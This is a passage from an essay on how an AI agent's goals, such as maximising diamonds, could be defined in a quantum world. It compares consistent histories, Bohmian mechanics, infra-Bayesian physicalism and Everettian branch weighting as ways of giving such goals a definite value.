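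A consistent set that leaves something undecided has a continuum of incompatible extensions. Most are harmless to an agent whose goal concerns only the diamond, since it can leave the other events out. But the agent must add the goal first, because it can't do so after adding an event that interferes with the goal. In Gell-Mann and Hartle's generalised theory, the universe also has a fixed final condition. Dowker and Kent show that, for almost any such condition that leaves the known past and its probabilities unchanged, a given non-trivial statement about the future becomes inconsistent. An agent in such a universe would need a theory of the final condition before it could evaluate its goal, even at one moment.

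Designers couldn't avoid these problems by adding a second goal, that the world should stay quasiclassical, and Griffiths uses the three detectors to explain why. Kent had argued that someone who assumes a quasiclassical world should give E a probability of 1/3 in the first set but 1 in the second, where the only alternative to E is a superposition. Griffiths replies that "quasiclassical" has no projector. Any subspace that contains both "C fired" and "D fired" also contains their superpositions, so the word refers to a choice of description, not a condition of the detectors. Asking whether the world will be quasiclassical tomorrow is like asking whether tomorrow's coarse-graining will use large cells. Designers can tell an agent to use quasiclassical descriptions, but they can't reward it for bringing about a quasiclassical world as they could for bringing about a diamond.

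### Beyond everyday variables

Most human goals concern things like diamonds, bodies and houses. These are slow, coarse variables in the stable region that Strasberg and colleagues describe. Different descriptions of them nearly commute. Riedel and colleagues add that even if Griffiths is right and every set is equally valid, observers can read only records that are local in space and time, which greatly eases the set selection problem. An agent that moved diamonds around would probably never encounter two descriptions that gave its goal noticeably different values.

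The reply fails if an agent builds large devices that stay in superposition. Suppose a quantum computer runs a program that reaches an equal superposition of the states 0 and 1 at three o'clock, then runs backwards and returns to its starting state by five. Someone who cares only whether the program was in state 0 at three can use a probability of 1/2. Someone who cares whether it was in state 0 at three and in the starting state at five has no probability to use, because the squared lengths for "0, then start" and "1, then start" are 1/4 each and add up to only 1/2, although the computer is certain to be in its starting state at five. This would matter a great deal if the program were a simulated person and state 0 meant that the person was in pain.

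A thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner raises the same difficulty from inside the device. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a spin that is in an equal superposition of up and down. Wigner, outside, describes the whole laboratory as a superposition of "the friend saw up" and "the friend saw down", and can in principle measure whether it is in exactly that superposition. The Schrödinger equation predicts that the answer is certainly yes. If the friend believes that the state collapsed when the spin gave a definite result, the friend expects yes with probability 1/2. Suppose the friend can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Wigner gets yes. The friend should buy the ticket if they trust the Schrödinger equation's prediction, but refuse it if they believe the state collapsed.

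An AI with a large quantum memory could be troubled by such ambiguities even if people are not. Dowker and Kent consider the suggestion that the ambiguities would trouble only other kinds of creature, and that people needn't be concerned if they can predict their own experiences.

The third premise holds only for quantum theory without additions. The de Broglie–Bohm theory adds definite particle positions, and the quantum state guides how they change. Dowker and Kent remark that such variables serve roughly the same purpose as a good rule for selecting sets. In this theory, each particle passes through one slit, so the goal about the left slit would have a value whether or not the lamp was on. Kosoy objects that an agent's observations would have to depend on positions alone, and that the theory conflicts with relativity because it needs a preferred frame of reference. Adlam agrees with the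 philosopher David Wallace that the approach is very hard to extend to quantum field theory, in which particles and their positions appear only at certain energy scales. An AI might still adopt such a theory, and its goal would then be subject to de Blanc's problem but not the set selection problem.

### Ordinary probability inside a learned model

The argument also works only if the AI's world model is quantum in the relevant sense. A neural network on a digital computer stores definite numbers, so any two ways of grouping its activations have a common refinement, and uncertainty about which activations represent "diamond" is always classical.

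A network can still represent a quantum system, for example by storing the state |z+⟩ as the numbers 1 and 0. We can ask at the same time whether the first number is above a half and whether the two numbers are equal. Both questions are about the computer's memory, and neither is about whether the spin is up along x. The network's description of the spin is ordinary data, but the alternatives that the data describes may have no common refinement. Interpreting the network correctly would show which quantum state it predicts, but not which set of histories to use.

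Predicting sensor data doesn't require a network to choose a set either. For any fixed policy, the record of the network's inputs at the end of a run has an ordinary probability distribution. Quantum incompatibility appears only in how this distribution changes when the agent chooses a different experiment. A model good enough for planning could therefore list probabilities for each policy without using projectors. An AI that knew quantum field theory would also probably still describe thieves and vaults in everyday terms most of the time, as physicists do.

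When a classical concept in a learned model turns out to be ambiguous, a cautious agent can keep both versions and let people decide later. A diamond maximizer could count carbon-12 and carbon-14 separately until someone told it whether both matter. An agent can't always preserve two incompatible quantum descriptions in this way. In the double-slit experiment, recording which slit the particle passed through destroys the interference pattern, and without the record there may be no fact about the slit for anyone to ask about later.

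### Valuing computations

One way to avoid choosing a set is to define goals over computations instead of physical histories, as Kosoy and Appel propose in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their theory lets the description of physical states vary from one hypothesis to another. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives from a hypothesis which computations the universe carries out. If someone calculates the 700th digit of pi, for example, the universe has carried out that computation whether the calculator is made of classical atoms or quantum fields. An agent that cares about which computations are carried out could in principle keep its goal when its theory of physics changes.

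An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the worst expected loss across the set. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a simple model to show that this suits quantum theory. In the model, the agent is a policy with a memory tape for its observations and actions, and the agent and its environment together follow the Schrödinger equation without collapse. For each policy, the Born rule gives a distribution for every quantity one could measure on the whole system at any one time. The agent's belief includes every joint distribution that agrees with all of these, because quantum theory doesn't specify how non-commuting quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then gives a belief about which copies of the agent exist, each of which has seen a different series of observations.

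This approach needs no preferred set, for a reason similar to the one in the single-moment reply. It applies the Born rule only to quantities at one time, and it includes the agent's past only through what is on the tape at that time. Spin components along three axes at successive times can have pairwise probabilities that no joint distribution reproduces. But the model requires only separate distributions, and multiplying them always gives a joint distribution.

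The resulting picture lies between collapse and many worlds. Several copies of the agent can exist in different branches, but some branches may contain none. When losses build up over many steps, the best long-run policies are the same as under the textbook collapse rule. A single choice can differ, because the framework tends to give low-loss branches more weight than the Born rule does. In a decision problem based on Wigner's friend, the framework favours the choice that follows from the Schrödinger equation over the one that follows from collapse.

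The translation problem remains. The essay concedes that converting an ordinary loss function into one about computations can be difficult. Someone who wants diamonds would have to name a computation that only diamonds carry out, or else a simulated diamond might count as much as a real one. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that the same information can take different forms, and that reading a wine's label is not the same as drinking the wine.

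The original framework also requires that running more computations never make an outcome worse. One can always enlarge the description of the physical world to include another copy of a computation, so the highest probability that it runs, over all the distributions the agent considers, is 1. An agent that judged by the worst case and wanted to prevent a computation would therefore expect to fail whatever it did, so that goal couldn't guide its choices. The requirement fits badly with human values, since people want some things, such as suffering, not to happen. Kosoy has since worked on a version without it, but says that the quantum results need rechecking for that version.

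The simple model also divides the world into agent and environment in advance. A fuller version would have to explain how the agent arises within the physics, and the essay describes such an account only informally.

### Valuing branches

Everettian quantum mechanics, the many-worlds interpretation, keeps the Schrödinger equation and treats all the branches it produces as real. An agent could then value each branch as it would a single classical world and weight that value by the branch's squared length. This would cover goals about histories, because each branch has its own past in which the diamond either survived or didn't.

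David Deutsch and Wallace argued that a rational agent has to use these weights. Suppose a measurement has two results with equal amplitudes, and the agent wins a prize in one branch. Moving the prize to the other branch changes nothing the agent cares about, so the two branches must have equal weight. Now suppose the results have Born weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the prize is in the heavier branch. A further measurement can split that branch into two equal ones without affecting the prize. Two of the three equal branches then contain the prize, so the agent should value the gamble at 2/3 of the prize's full value. The argument assumes that the agent doesn't care about branching for its own sake. An agent that wanted as many happy branches as possible would violate this assumption, and it would also have to count branches, whose number depends on how finely one describes the world.

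The weights don't determine what the branches are. Mulder illustrates this with a cat that ends up asleep or awake depending on a spin. One can divide the same state into an awake branch and an asleep branch, or into two parts, A and B, each an equal superposition of awake and asleep. Suppose the agent's goal is an awake cat, the awake branch has a weight of 0.9, and both branches have positive amplitudes. The goal's value is then 0.9. But A has a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the cat is awake with probability 1/2 in each, so an agent that treated A and B as separate worlds would calculate 0.5. The error comes from ignoring interference between A and B. An agent whose utility was a self-adjoint operator would get 0.9 under any division of the state.

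Decoherence rules out A and B as branches. But Mulder notes that it selects a range of similar descriptions rather than exactly one, and that for a short time there may be no answer to whether two branches have separated. For an ordinary cat, these differences hardly affect the value of the goal. They could matter inside a large coherent device, where decoherence might not produce branches at all.

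Mulder also argues that decoherence alone doesn't show that the awake and asleep branches are more real than A and B. For that, Wallace relies on what he calls Dennett's Criterion, under which a pattern counts as a real thing if theories that include it are useful for explaining and predicting. If "useful" meant useful for the agent's purposes, the agent's goal and the branches would depend on each other. Wallace rejects that reading and ties usefulness to explanation and prediction, which are the same for agents with different goals. On his reading, an AI and its designers should recognise roughly the same branches wherever decoherence is strong, but they would be relying on a principle about what counts as real that the quantum formalism doesn't contain.

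Adlam raises a difficulty about learning the weights. People believe the Born rule because experiments have produced results in the predicted proportions. But in Everett's theory some branches contain long runs of misleading results, and Adlam argues that the theory can't justify assuming we are in one of the heavier branches. An AI that valued branches by weight would have to make the same assumption. In a branch with misleading results, it could have the goal its designers intended and still choose badly because it had learned the wrong weights.
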